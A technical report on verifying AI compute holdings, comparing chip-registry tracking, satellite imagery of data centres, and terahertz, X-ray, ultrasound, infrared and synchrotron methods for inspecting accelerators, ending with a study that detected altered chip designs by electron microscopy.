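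Public data give a rough test. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers can attribute 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI's catalogue of buildings covers 46% of computing capacity. This comparison overstates how well chips can be tracked, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The figure for buildings is also uncertain, and the upper end of its interval is 79%.

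A harder problem is the precision that chip tracking needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is also enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. To rule out even one such cluster by accounting alone, a register of 20.2 million chips would have to be correct to within 0.05%. A register that included 99% of the chips would omit about 200,000, enough for twenty such clusters.

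That precision looks achievable for chips that have not yet left the factory, because each one can be registered before anyone has a chance to divert it. Nobody has shown that a later inventory of the millions already sold could come close. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden capacity matters only when an agreement begins. That initial search could remain important for years, especially if the agreement halted production and left old chips as the only ones available.

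The claim that tracking is more reliable is therefore well supported for future chips but unproven for existing ones. For existing chips, searching for buildings at least provides evidence that does not depend on sales records. It can rule out some large, undisguised sites, which are the most convenient places to put many missing chips. Interviews and whistleblowers may do more to find smaller sites.

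### What the exterior cannot reveal about the hardware

Finding a building does not establish what is in it. FAS cites an objection by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. FAS replies that images still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity, which is compatible with the objection. Images taken before the roof goes on may even let an analyst estimate the number of rows of racks from the foundations, but the chips arrive after the building is covered, so the images do not show them.

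Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip model from who owns the building and what that company has been buying. A wrong inference can badly distort the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia supplies 170 MW to its computing equipment and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 1,180 per megawatt on Epoch AI's figures. So two buildings with identical cooling yards could differ in computing capacity by a factor of 2.5, even if the power estimate were perfect.

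An image also cannot show how the accelerators connect to one another or which customer is using them. The customer's identity is often secret even when the owner is known. An image can show the capacity of the cooling equipment but not its actual load, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. A later image may not reveal even a complete change of hardware. If an owner replaced H100 servers with GB200 racks at the same total power, the hall's computing capacity would nearly double, but its heat output would stay the same and the fans outside might not change.

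## What can terahertz imaging show inside AI hardware?

Once the owner lets an inspector into the hall, the inspector can bring an instrument within centimetres of the hardware, and terahertz waves look promising at that distance. They pass through many of the plastics and ceramics that enclose electronic parts, and they are safe to use around people because their photons carry too little energy to ionise atoms. Manufacturers already use them to check car paint and pipe coatings. However, the verification proposals above do not rely on terahertz imaging, and none of the experiments below involved an AI accelerator, so the case for using it on AI hardware is inferred from the inspection of other electronics.

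Bandyopadhyay, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Electronic Terahertz Imaging for Industrial Applications*, review the current state of the technology and expect industry to adopt it within the next decade. They say one reason it has spread slowly so far is that another technology often does the job already. A good test for using it in server inspection is whether inspectors could already do the job with an ordinary camera, a screwdriver or an X-ray machine.

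### How the instruments form an image

A pulsed system, also called a time-domain system, starts with a laser whose flashes last about 100 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Part of each flash hits a crystal or a small antenna, which turns it into a terahertz pulse about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) long. The pulse travels to the sample, and some of it reflects at every boundary between materials. The rest of the flash goes to the detector and switches it on for an instant. By delaying that part slightly more each time, the operator builds up a record of the returning electric field. An echo that arrives a time t after the echo from the surface comes from a depth of:

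d = c × t / (2 × n)

Here c is the speed of light and n is the refractive index, the factor by which the material slows the wave. In a plastic with an index of 2, an echo that lags by 13 picoseconds comes from 1 mm below the surface.

This record covers a single spot, so the machine has to move the beam or the sample and repeat the measurement for each new spot. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that the first image of this kind, in 1995, took more than an hour, and that commercial systems now need less than a microsecond per pixel. At that speed, the mechanical movement would take up most of the time.

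A radar-type scanner transmits continuously and sweeps its frequency steadily upwards. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the distance. The scanner measures this difference by mixing the echo with a copy of the outgoing wave. It can separate two surfaces, one behind the other, if the gap between them in air is at least:

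Δd = c / (2 × B)

B is the range of frequencies in the sweep, so a 100 GHz sweep gives a resolution of 1.5 mm. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe such a scanner on a production line for radomes, the covers over aircraft radar antennas. It combined two sweeps that together ran from 70 to 170 GHz, and it revealed a place where glass-fibre panels had come away from the carbon form beneath them. A circuit board also consists largely of glass fibre and resin, but its copper layers are often only about a tenth of a millimetre apart, so this scanner would merge several of them into one echo. Radio regulations also prohibit all active transmission in some bands below 275 GHz, such as 200 to 209 GHz, so an inspector might have to shield the scanner.

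A terahertz camera records the whole picture at once with an array of detectors. One commercial model in the review has 320 × 240 pixels on a 16 × 12 mm sensor and takes 25 images per second. Another has only 64 × 64 pixels, but each is 1.5 mm wide, so together they cover 96 × 96 mm, and it takes 50 images per second. Essentially all commercial cameras measure only the wave's intensity and lose its phase (the position of its peaks and troughs), which would carry information about depth. An array that records phase by the established method needs a continuous connection to every detector, which limits it to fewer than 100 pixels.

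Cameras also need a strong source, because they spread its power over the whole scene. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues say real-time imaging needs tens or hundreds of milliwatts. Commercial sources supply 40 milliwatts at 300 GHz, where the wavelength is 1 mm. Power falls steeply at higher frequencies, although in 2023 scientists at Canon got 10 milliwatts at 450 GHz from a chip with 36 linked oscillators. Getting a finer image therefore often means imaging more slowly.

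Near-field methods get around the diffraction limit by working very close to the object. Detail finer than about half a wavelength leaves a pattern in the electric field near the surface, but the pattern does not travel. For lines a small distance d apart, its strength at a height z is roughly e^(−2πz/d) of the value at the surface, so at a height equal to d only 0.2% remains. The instrument's distance from the surface therefore can't be much greater than the size of the detail it needs to detect.

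The most extreme version uses a sharp metal tip to scatter the field and can resolve tens of nanometres. Researchers have imaged single transistors this way on cut and polished samples. An intact accelerator is much harder to image because its transistors lie beneath nearly a millimetre of silicon, and the tip detects only what is directly below it. Even if the transistors were exposed, the method would be too slow. An 814 mm² logic die contains about 3 × 10¹¹ points at a spacing of 50 nanometres, so at a millisecond per point the scan would take about ten years.

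### Experiments on hidden circuits

In *Non-invasive, near-field terahertz imaging of hidden objects using a single pixel detector* (2015), Stantchev, Sun and colleagues imaged a gold circuit pattern through a silicon wafer 115 µm thick. They used the wafer to shape the terahertz beam. An array of tiny mirrors, like the one in a projector, cast a pattern of bright and dark squares on the front of the wafer. Light frees electrons in silicon and makes it conduct, so the bright squares blocked the terahertz pulse that arrived with the light, while the dark squares let it through. The patterned pulse then passed through the wafer and the gold pattern on the far side to a single detector, which recorded one number.

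One number does not make a picture, but many of them do if the patterns differ. The readings form a list Φ, which depends on the unknown brightness of the pixels, Ψ:

Φ = W × Ψ, so Ψ = W⁻¹ × Φ

Each row of the matrix W records which squares were open in one pattern. An image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 unknowns, so it needs 4,096 patterns. Each pattern lets through about half the beam, which gives a much cleaner image than measuring the pixels one at a time.

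The experiment resolved details of about 103 µm, although the strongest wavelength in the pulse was 375 µm. It also detected breaks only 8 µm wide in wires 50 µm across. The breaks were visible when the electric field pointed along the wire but not when it pointed across it, so an inspector looking for faults would have to scan with the field in two directions. Stantchev and colleagues give the measuring time per pattern as 500 milliseconds in one part of their paper and 50 in another, so an image 2.6 mm wide would take either 34 or 3.4 minutes.

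These results came from favourable conditions. The sample, which Stantchev and colleagues call a printed circuit board, was a gold film 250 nanometres thick on the back of the same wafer that shaped the beam, so the hidden object was in effect touching the instrument. The silicon was also very pure, and its thickness was the main limit on the resolution. An accelerator's logic die is almost seven times as thick, and a real circuit board has several layers of copper.

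In *Terahertz imaging through emissivity control* (2023), Mrnka, Penketh and colleagues removed the need for a terahertz source. All warm objects emit some terahertz radiation, and silicon emits more where light makes it conductive. They heated a wafer to 120 °C and lit it with patterns from an ordinary LED, so it glowed in terahertz patterns, and then calculated the image in the same way. Because this thermal glow is incoherent, the images don't have the interference patterns that laser-based systems can produce.

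The samples included a radio tag between a layer of plastic and a layer of paper. The plastic was mostly transparent, while the ring of copper wiring and the chip inside it were opaque. Two thin leads between the ring and the chip were only faintly visible. The system could not resolve details smaller than about 1.2 mm, because the freed electrons spread through the silicon and blurred the pattern. Imaging an area 27 mm square took 44 minutes for the hidden objects and 176 minutes for a test target. Mrnka and colleagues estimate that a detector three times as sensitive would cut these times almost tenfold.

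The closest match to an accelerator is a circuit board that Silva, Plöschner and colleagues scanned in *Detectorless 3D terahertz imaging* (2024). They looked inside one of its packaged chips, a small Texas Instruments amplifier. Their quantum cascade laser, a type of semiconductor laser, emits at 2.85 THz, a wavelength of 105 µm. A lens focuses the beam on the sample, and the reflection returns through the same lens into the laser. There it interferes with the wave inside and changes the laser's voltage, so the laser is also the detector. The laser's narrow opening accepts mainly light from the point in focus, as the pinhole in a confocal microscope does.

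The system's best lateral resolution was 71 µm, measured on a test target using a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.5. For the circuit board, the researchers used a weaker lens with a resolution of about 100 µm. A 50 × 40 mm scan with 400,000 pixels took 150 seconds. The images show the board's copper tracks and the bonding pads inside the chip's package.

Silva and colleagues report a depth resolution of a fifth of a wavelength, or 21 µm, which they get from the phase of the reflection. The phase gives the height of whatever surface dominates the echo, but it repeats whenever the height in air changes by half a wavelength, or 52 µm, so a larger step is ambiguous without other information. Separating two layers at the same spot depends instead on the depth over which the beam stays in focus. With the weaker lens, this was about ten wavelengths, or 1 mm, which is thicker than many whole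 packages. The system can therefore measure the relief of a buried surface well, but it is much less able to distinguish stacked layers.

The table compares the instruments on the task of imaging a 50 × 40 cm area, roughly the size of a board that carries eight accelerator modules. The last column is the time per image multiplied by the number of images, and it excludes the time needed to move the instrument.

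| Instrument | Frequency | Detail | Area per image | Time per image | Time for 50 × 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner of Silva and colleagues | 2.85 THz | About 0.1 mm | 50 × 40 mm | 150 seconds | 4 hours |
| Heated wafer of Mrnka and colleagues | Below 1.5 THz | 1.2 mm | 27 × 27 mm | 44 minutes | 8 days |
| Near-field system of Stantchev and colleagues | 0.2 to 2 THz | 0.1 mm | 2.6 × 2.6 mm | 3.4 or 34 minutes | 10 weeks or 2 years |
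| Commercial 64 × 64 camera | 0.05 to 0.7 THz | 1.5 mm pixels | 96 × 96 mm | 0.02 seconds | Under a second |

In this comparison, only the laser scanner gives useful detail in an acceptable time, but its laser has to be kept in a vacuum and mechanically cooled to 50 kelvin (−223 °C). The other two laboratory systems also have expensive parts. Stantchev and colleagues needed an amplified femtosecond laser, while Mrnka and colleagues used a cheaper source but needed a detector in a helium cryostat. According to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, the source and detector are major costs in near-field microscopes too, especially when they need deep cooling. Terahertz cameras work at room temperature, but an array with as many pixels as an ordinary camera would take up a whole silicon wafer and be prohibitively expensive.

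Software can make up for some of these weaknesses. Stantchev and colleagues could still recognise their circuit with only a quarter of the patterns, but some fine detail was missing, and an inspector may need that detail.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a neural network that reconstructs terahertz images. It was trained on simulations made from 70,000 photographs of handwritten digits because large collections of real terahertz images do not yet exist. They caution that networks trained purely on data often fail outside the situations they were trained for. A network trained on genuine boards might remove an added component from the image, or restore a missing one, because it fills gaps with patterns from its training data. Two parties that distrust each other would therefore have reason to keep the raw measurements and agree on the software beforehand.

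### From a closed rack to a removed package

Terahertz imaging can't show anything useful through the steel of a closed rack or server. Terahertz waves can enter through the ventilation holes, but the small size of the holes limits the resolution. For a part 10 cm behind a hole 5 mm wide, the diffraction limit at 1 THz is about 6 mm. Visible light through the same hole could in principle resolve 0.01 mm, so an inspector would do better with a torch and a small camera. Terahertz imaging is better only through materials that block visible light but not terahertz waves, such as cardboard, foam or opaque plastic. It could show that a sealed carton contains a metal case of about the right size, but not what is inside the case.

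Even with the lid off, heat sinks cover the accelerators, and the fins reflect terahertz waves just as the case did. In a liquid-cooled tray, the metal cold plates reflect the waves and the water inside the plates absorbs them. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give water an absorption coefficient of about 100 per centimetre at the low end of the terahertz range and 550 at 3 THz. At the lower value, 1 mm of water lets through only 0.005% of the power.

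The open server contains many smaller chips in black plastic packages, including those that control power and manage the machine. Silva and colleagues scanned a chip of this kind, an amplifier. Unlike a photograph, a scan could show whether the pads and the piece of silicon inside have the expected outline. This might reveal a crude substitute for a minor component, but it would be of little help in counting the accelerators or identifying their model.

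Terahertz imaging cannot show most of the circuit board's interior. The board's glass fibre and resin absorb strongly above about 1 THz, so inspectors tend to need lower frequencies, which give coarser images. Even at lower frequencies, the waves are blocked by the broad copper sheets inside a server board that distribute power and reduce interference. A scan from above can show the tracks over the uppermost sheet, and a scan from below can show those under the lowest sheet, but the layers between stay hidden. Transmission through the whole board fails wherever one of the sheets is continuous.

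The most interesting case is a bare board, with the heat sinks removed and the packages still in place. Whether terahertz waves can get through the exposed back of an H100's silicon depends on doping, the impurities that manufacturers add to make silicon conduct. For lightly doped silicon, the absorption coefficient is approximately:

α = Z₀ / (n × ρ)

Z₀ is the impedance of empty space (377 ohms), n is the refractive index (3.4 for silicon), and ρ is the silicon's resistivity. Stantchev and colleagues' wafer had a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-centimetres and absorbed about 0.1% of the power. At 10 ohm-centimetres, a common value for chip wafers, a die 0.775 mm thick would transmit about 43% of the power on the way in and 18% after the return trip, before losses at the surfaces. The formula somewhat overestimates absorption at 1 THz, so the true transmission would be higher. But chipmakers also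 use wafers with a heavily doped base, at around 0.01 ohm-centimetres. Such silicon behaves like a poor metal with a skin depth of about 5 µm, so the die would be completely opaque. An inspector therefore cannot assume that the silicon is transparent without testing a genuine unit.

Even if the silicon is transparent, the wave then meets the transistors and their dense copper wiring. These features are thousands of times smaller than the wavelength, so the wiring reflects roughly like a sheet of metal. The scan would show a bright rectangle 28 mm wide. It could measure the silicon's thickness from the delay between echoes and perhaps find a crack, but it could not distinguish one circuit design from another. A near-field instrument would not help, because the circuit is 0.775 mm below the surface and the signal from its fine pattern fades long before reaching the surface.

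Memory may be a better target. Nvidia's H200 has the same main die as the H100, but it has a sixth working memory stack where the H100 has an inert spacer, so counting working stacks would help distinguish the two. If the top chip in a stack is 0.1 mm thick, its metal wiring should return an echo about 2 picoseconds after the surface echo. With a plain silicon spacer 0.7 mm thick, the next echo would come from the underside, about 16 picoseconds after the surface echo. A pulsed system can easily separate the two delays, and a stack a centimetre wide is large enough for even a coarse scan.

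This test is only a calculation so far, and it could fail in several ways. Heavy doping would remove both echoes, and a film of coolant or thermal paste on the surface could weaken or distort them. A spacer made from a defective memory stack would look the same as a working stack, since the echo depends on the structure and not on whether the part works. X-ray imaging can also detect the metal connections inside a stack, regardless of doping. Still, the experiment would be cheap for a laboratory that has a pulsed system and two broken accelerators.

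Taking the package off the board reveals little more. The underside has solder contacts and several copper layers that block terahertz waves from passing through the package. The view from above stays the same, and the only new view is of the contacts from below, which an ordinary camera would show more sharply. This small gain hardly justifies removal, which requires melting the solder and can damage an expensive part.

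Removing and refitting the heat sinks would take longer than the scanning itself. The laser scanner covers 50 × 40 mm in 150 seconds, enough for the main die and some or all of the memory around it. At one scan per package, scanning the 5,000 accelerators in the hall from the earlier example would take about 208 hours. A technician would also have to shut down the server, remove the heat sink and clean the surface before each scan, then apply new thermal material afterwards. An inspector could do this for a sample, but once the heat sink is off, they could also use visible light or infrared, which can resolve finer detail because their wavelengths are far shorter.

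Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect developments such as larger cameras, stronger sources and better reconstruction, which would make scans faster and cheaper but would not help them penetrate a heat sink or a copper sheet. The gold film in the 2015 experiment appeared opaque even though it was about 140 times thinner than an ordinary copper layer in a circuit board.

### Recognising a chip by its terahertz response

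Some researchers use terahertz waves to decide whether a chip is genuine without trying to read its circuit. The simplest approach is to look for signs of counterfeiting. A dealer selling an old chip as new may sand off the markings and paint on a fresh black surface. The extra layer changes the strength and delay of the echo, and the sanding changes the thickness of the plastic. A transmission scan can also show bond wires or a metal frame of the wrong shape. These methods suit small chips in plastic packages, but they reveal much less about an accelerator with exposed silicon, no bond wires and copper layers underneath.

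A second approach uses the chip's own transistors as detectors. Terahertz waves that reach a transistor can produce a small steady voltage, which is also how many of the cameras described above work. The tester moves a focused beam across the chip and records the voltages at its pins. The resulting pattern depends on the circuit and on how the beam reaches it. Software then compares this pattern with those of known genuine chips. The method does not need to resolve single transistors, so it can work even though terahertz wavelengths are much longer than a transistor.

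With an accelerator, the beam still has to get past the heat sink and through the silicon, and the tester needs electrical access to contacts underneath the package. The software also needs genuine examples, ideally from several production batches and of different ages, or it may flag ordinary variation as substitution.

A high score at separating intact chips from damaged ones would be little evidence that the software could tell an H100 from the very similar H800. Even if the test wrongly rejected only 2% of genuine chips, it would flag about 100 accelerators in a hall of 5,000 genuine ones.

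Terahertz reflectometry is the one terahertz technique that copper does not block, because its signal travels along the copper. A probe sends a very short electrical pulse into a contact on the package. The pulse runs along the internal wiring and partly reflects wherever the wiring changes, for example at a break or a short circuit. As in pulsed imaging, the delay before the reflection returns gives the distance to that point, in this case with a precision of tens of micrometres. Chip companies use commercial versions to find faults in complex packages.

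An inspector could use the same measurement to compare a suspect package's wiring with a reference unit's. A mismatch would be good evidence that the package designs differ, but a match would be weaker evidence that the products are the same, because two products can share a package and differ in settings inside the silicon that the pulse does not detect. The probe also has to touch the contacts, so if accelerators are soldered to their modules, inspectors would in practice have to remove a few and test them in a laboratory.

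## What can X-rays, infrared light and sound show that terahertz waves cannot?

X-rays and sound pass through metal that stops terahertz waves, and near-infrared light passes through silicon at a wavelength almost 300 times shorter than a 1 THz wave's. Between them, these methods can inspect anything from a sealed crate to a single transistor. Finer detail generally requires a smaller sample, and inspectors usually have to take the chip apart to see details smaller than about a micrometre. As with the terahertz work, none of the experiments involved an AI accelerator.

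### X-raying crates and racks

Customs services already X-ray whole shipping containers. A small particle accelerator fires electrons at a metal target, which gives off a thin fan of X-rays with energies of up to several MeV (million electronvolts). The container moves through the fan, and a line of detectors on the far side records the image strip by strip. The detectors are a few millimetres wide, so the image doesn't show details much smaller than that. Powerful scanners can image through about 30 cm of steel. A scan takes from seconds to a few minutes, and a scanner generally costs millions of dollars.

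A server's weight and dimensions are enough to estimate what share of X-rays would pass through it. A DGX H100, the eight-accelerator server from the earlier example, weighs about 130 kg and measures 482 × 897 mm from above, so a vertical ray crosses on average about 30 grams of material per square centimetre. At 3 MeV, a reasonable average for the rays from a strong scanner, steel and copper both have an attenuation coefficient of about 0.036 cm²/g. About a third of the rays would pass, compared with about 1% at 200 keV.

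A 10 mm copper block removes a further 28% of the 3 MeV rays, so a heat sink stands out. The logic die beneath it removes less than 1%, which would be too little to distinguish from variations in the metal. A cargo scan can therefore count heat sinks, but it can't confirm that each one has an accelerator under it.

The image also depends on the direction of the beam. The accelerators lie flat in two rows of four, so a vertical beam through a boxed server shows eight separate blocks, while a horizontal beam shows them overlapping. In a rack, a vertical beam would cross four servers, and only about 1% of the rays would get through. A horizontal beam would cross one server at a time, and nearly a quarter would get through. An inspector could reliably count the servers from the horizontal image, but anyone who can open the rack door can count them without it.

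This makes cargo scanning more useful at a port or factory gate than in a data hall. It could show that a crate declared as eight-accelerator servers contains machines of the right shape and density, without anyone breaking the seals. Some scanners alternate between two X-ray energies, which helps to distinguish plastics, light metals and heavy metals, but this does not identify a chip. One scan usually delivers well under a thousandth of a gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), while commercial chips typically tolerate tens of grays, so the risk of damage is negligible.

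### Radiography and CT of servers, boards and packages

A radiograph is a single X-ray shadow in which everything along a ray's path overlaps. Computed tomography (CT) separates the overlapping parts. The machine turns the object in small steps and records hundreds or thousands of shadows. A computer then calculates how much each small cube of the object, called a voxel, must absorb to produce those shadows.

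The voxels can't be much smaller than the width of the scanned area divided by the number of detector pixels across it. A server measures about 1 m diagonally, so a detector 4,000 pixels wide gives voxels of about 0.25 mm. For an accelerator package 6 cm wide, the same detector gives voxels of 0.015 mm. The operator gets the smaller voxels by moving the package closer to the X-ray source, so that its shadow fills the detector.

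A full CT scan of a server also needs rays that pass through it along its longest side. These rays cross about 76 g/cm² of material on average, and at 200 keV only about one in 90,000 gets through. An ordinary industrial X-ray tube is therefore too weak, and the scan would need one of the few large CT machines that use a particle accelerator as their source. Such a scan could reveal an undeclared circuit board or storage drive. But *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI research institute MIRI, points out that inspectors can also find undeclared drives by opening the server, which requires some downtime but no scanner. X-rays are most useful for parts that are hard to open, such as power supplies and chip packages.

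A bare circuit board is hard to scan with CT because, when the board is edge-on, the X-rays must cross up to half a metre of copper and glass fibre. A variant called laminography tilts the beam so that it never runs along the board, but without the side views, features smear in the depth direction. Electronics manufacturers routinely use both kinds of machine to check solder joints hidden under packages. The machines cost from roughly $100,000 to over $1 million, and a scan takes minutes to hours.

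Inspectors could use these X-ray machines to look for parts that terahertz waves can't reach. A laminography scan of a board can show a component or track between two copper sheets, and a CT scan of a package can show a chip that should not be there. CT should also distinguish a working memory stack from the H100's inert spacer. A scan limited to one stack, 1 cm across, would have voxels of about 2.5 µm, fine enough to show the vertical copper connections that the spacer lacks.

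Individual circuits are smaller still. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) gives the resolution of commercial X-ray CT tools as 300 nm to 1 µm, and concludes that the chip industry has no great option for rapid, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm. Chip factories need imaging results within about a day.

*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (2022) describes a laboratory instrument in which an electron microscope focuses its beam on a metal target only micrometres from the sample, creating a very small X-ray source. A superconducting detector measures the energy of each photon, so the instrument can separate the target's X-rays from the background. It imaged features 160 nm wide in six layers of a copper circuit, but the smallest features in an H100 are several times finer. The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. In the 2026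 work, a scan that had taken about 240 hours with a spectrometer became much faster with a camera-like detector.

At these magnifications the X-ray dose is much higher than in a cargo scan, because the part sits close to the source for a long time. X-rays free electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which can change how transistors behave or erase flash memory. *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods*, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, classes X-ray inspection as non-destructive but warns that it can destroy certain types of device. Inspectors would want to test the dose on a spare accelerator before scanning one that has to go back into service.

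### Ultrasound through a package

An acoustic microscope sends short pulses of ultrasound into a part and records the echoes. The part has to be under water or a water jet, because air hardly carries sound at these frequencies. An echo arises wherever the acoustic impedance Z, the density of a material times the speed of sound in it, changes. The share of the wave's amplitude that reflects is:

R = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

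At a boundary between silicon and copper, R is about 0.37, so only about 14% of the energy reflects and the rest continues. At a boundary between silicon and air, almost all of it reflects, which makes acoustic microscopy very sensitive to thin gaps. RF Essentials' *AS6171*, a supplier's glossary, likewise describes using X-rays to check that the die and its bond wires are in place, and acoustic microscopy to find voids or separated layers. Defects like these can suggest that someone has reworked or resealed a package.

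At 100 MHz, sound has a wavelength of 84 µm in silicon, so the finest lateral detail it can show is about 42 µm, which is far too coarse for circuits. Higher frequencies show more detail but fade faster. Sound at 100 MHz may still be enough to tell working memory from a spacer. If the top chip in a memory stack is 0.1 mm thick, the echo from its underside arrives 24 nanoseconds after the surface echo, compared with 166 nanoseconds for a 0.7 mm spacer. A 100 MHz pulse lasts only 10 to 20 nanoseconds, so the instrument could distinguish the two cases. Like the terahertz version, this test is only a calculation so far, and it has the same weakness if the spacer is a defective memory stack.

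A package takes several minutes to scan, and a machine costs very roughly $100,000 to $500,000. The sound does no harm, but technicians must first remove the heat sink. They must also keep water out of the connectors or dry the module carefully afterwards. *A Survey of Detection Methods for Die Attachment and Wire Bonding Defects* (2022) describes a dry alternative, in which a pulsed laser heats a point on the surface to start a wave and a laser detector measures the tiny movement the wave causes. These waves travel along the surface and weaken with depth, so they are less useful for buried layers.

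### Photographing circuits through the back of the silicon

Silicon changes from opaque to transparent between wavelengths of about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, just beyond visible light. Camera sensors are also made of silicon and detect only light that silicon absorbs, so they lose nearly all their sensitivity in the same range. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) uses the narrow overlap where some light passes through silicon and the sensor can still detect it. At 1,000 nm, a sensor keeps about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and silicon 0.3 mm thick passes about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about 100 times weaker than in ordinary photography, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can compensate.

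Huang removed the infrared-blocking filter from a digital camera, attached a microscope lens and lit the chips with 1,070 nm LEDs. The light passed through the back of the silicon, reflected off the metal nearest the transistors and returned to the camera. At 1.67 µm per pixel, he could identify the memory arrays and data converters in a 3.9 mm wide touchscreen controller still attached to its circuit board. At a higher magnification, with 1.13 µm per pixel, he could also see the large transistors that drive the external connections of a processor made in a 55 nm process. Ordinary logic gates were still blurred. A typical gate in a 28 nm process is 0.8 µm tall, while the diffraction limit at this wavelength is about 1 µm.

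Accelerators suit the method in one respect, because removing the heat sink and thermal paste exposes the back of the silicon. The die is thicker than in Huang's example, but at 1,070 nm roughly half the light would get through 0.775 mm of lightly doped silicon in each direction. Heavily doped silicon, which would block terahertz waves completely, should still let through about a tenth. At 1.13 µm per pixel, an 814 mm² die fills about 640 million pixels. A 24-megapixel camera could cover that in about 40 overlapping photographs, which would take perhaps ten minutes.

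The result would be a floor plan of the die showing its repeated computing blocks, memory areas and external connections. These differ between chip generations, so the photographs should reveal an older chip with a newer label. They would not show which blocks the manufacturer has switched off, or distinguish an H100 from an H800, which use the same basic silicon.

This is by far the cheapest way to look inside an exposed chip. Huang's modified camera can do some of the same things as a laser-scanning instrument that he says costs about a million dollars. The light does not damage the chip, so most of the cost and risk comes from removing and refitting the heat sink.

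Huang recommends infrared imaging mainly for use alongside electronic self-tests. A self-test can check circuits too small to photograph, but extra circuitry hidden in the chip could supply the right answers. If the test is complicated enough, that circuitry takes up enough area to show in an infrared image. The chip's designer has to plan for this, so the approach is more promising for future chips than for the millions already installed.

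### Synchrotron X-rays

To image individual wires without removing the layers above them, researchers use a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very bright X-rays. No available X-ray lens can focus the rays finely enough, so the researchers rely on a technique called ptychography. A beam illuminates a small spot, and a detector records the pattern of scattered rays. The sample then moves by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the last. After many steps, a computer finds an image that fits all the patterns.

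In 2017, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of an Intel chip in three dimensions this way, but they first had to cut out a small pillar so that the beam could reach it from every side. The institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes how combining ptychography with laminography removed that step in 2019. The researchers mounted a complete chip made in a 16 nm process and reached a resolution of 18.9 nm, enough to resolve all its layers of wiring.

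The method still requires substantial preparation. Woo (2020), in *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging*, reports that the researchers polished the silicon down to 20 µm before imaging it. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 6.2 keV X-rays on a similar chip with the same type of microscope. At that energy, only about one photon in thirty billion would pass through the full thickness of an H100's silicon, so an inspector would have to take the die off its package and grind away about 97% of the silicon. The measurement leaves the circuit intact, but the accelerator would probably not return to service. Laminography also left the reconstruction ambiguous in depth, particularly in how the layers stack.

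In the 2019 experiment, an overview scan of 300 × 300 µm at 500 nm resolution took 30 hours, and a scan of a circle 40 µm wide at 19 nm took another 60 hours (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020, *Chip Scan*). An H100 die has the area of about 650,000 such circles, so scanning all of it at 19 nm would take about 4,400 years at that speed. The die is also too large for the microscope, which accepts areas of up to 12 × 12 mm.

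Holler and colleagues predicted that certain improvements would make the X-ray beam about 10,000 times brighter, so that scanning 1 mm² at a resolution of 50 nm would take less than 30 hours. Even at that speed, scanning one H100 die could take almost three years and would not resolve its finest wiring. A researcher would therefore need to know in advance which few hundred micrometres to examine.

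Automatic checking has worked within such an area. Holler and colleagues changed the wiring pattern in a small part of the chip's design file, and their software found where the file no longer matched the X-ray image. They also checked that the connections extracted from part of the lowest metal layer matched the design.

Resolution has since improved faster than coverage. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm. Because the X-ray beam wobbled during long exposures, the researchers took many short ones, sorted them by the beam's position and added together those that matched. The sample was again a pillar cut from a chip, less than 5 µm wide. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) still judged the speed too low for inspecting chips on a large scale. Finer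 resolution also narrows the depth that stays in focus, and the radiation can damage the sample.

According to Woo, the world has more than a dozen such synchrotrons, but one may not be available when an inspector needs it. The parties would also have to guard the sample on its way there. Huang makes this point about any method that sends a chip away or tests a representative sample, since the tested device may not be the one later used.

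### Removing the layers and using an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope resolves a few nanometres, but its electrons do not travel far into a material, so a technician has to expose each layer before imaging it, which destroys the circuit. According to Woo, removing and imaging all the layers one by one can require tens of thousands of images per chip. To check the logic circuits, it can be enough to grind and etch away the silicon from the back and image only the lowest layer.

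In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this reveals alterations. They had four chips, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, and the original design files. One group made ten changes to each file, so that the chip appeared to differ from its design. In four places the chip had a logic cell (a small ready-made block that performs one operation) where the altered file had only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the file. A second group, which did not know where the changes were, aligned the microscope images with the files and used software to compare them cell by cell.

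| Process | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

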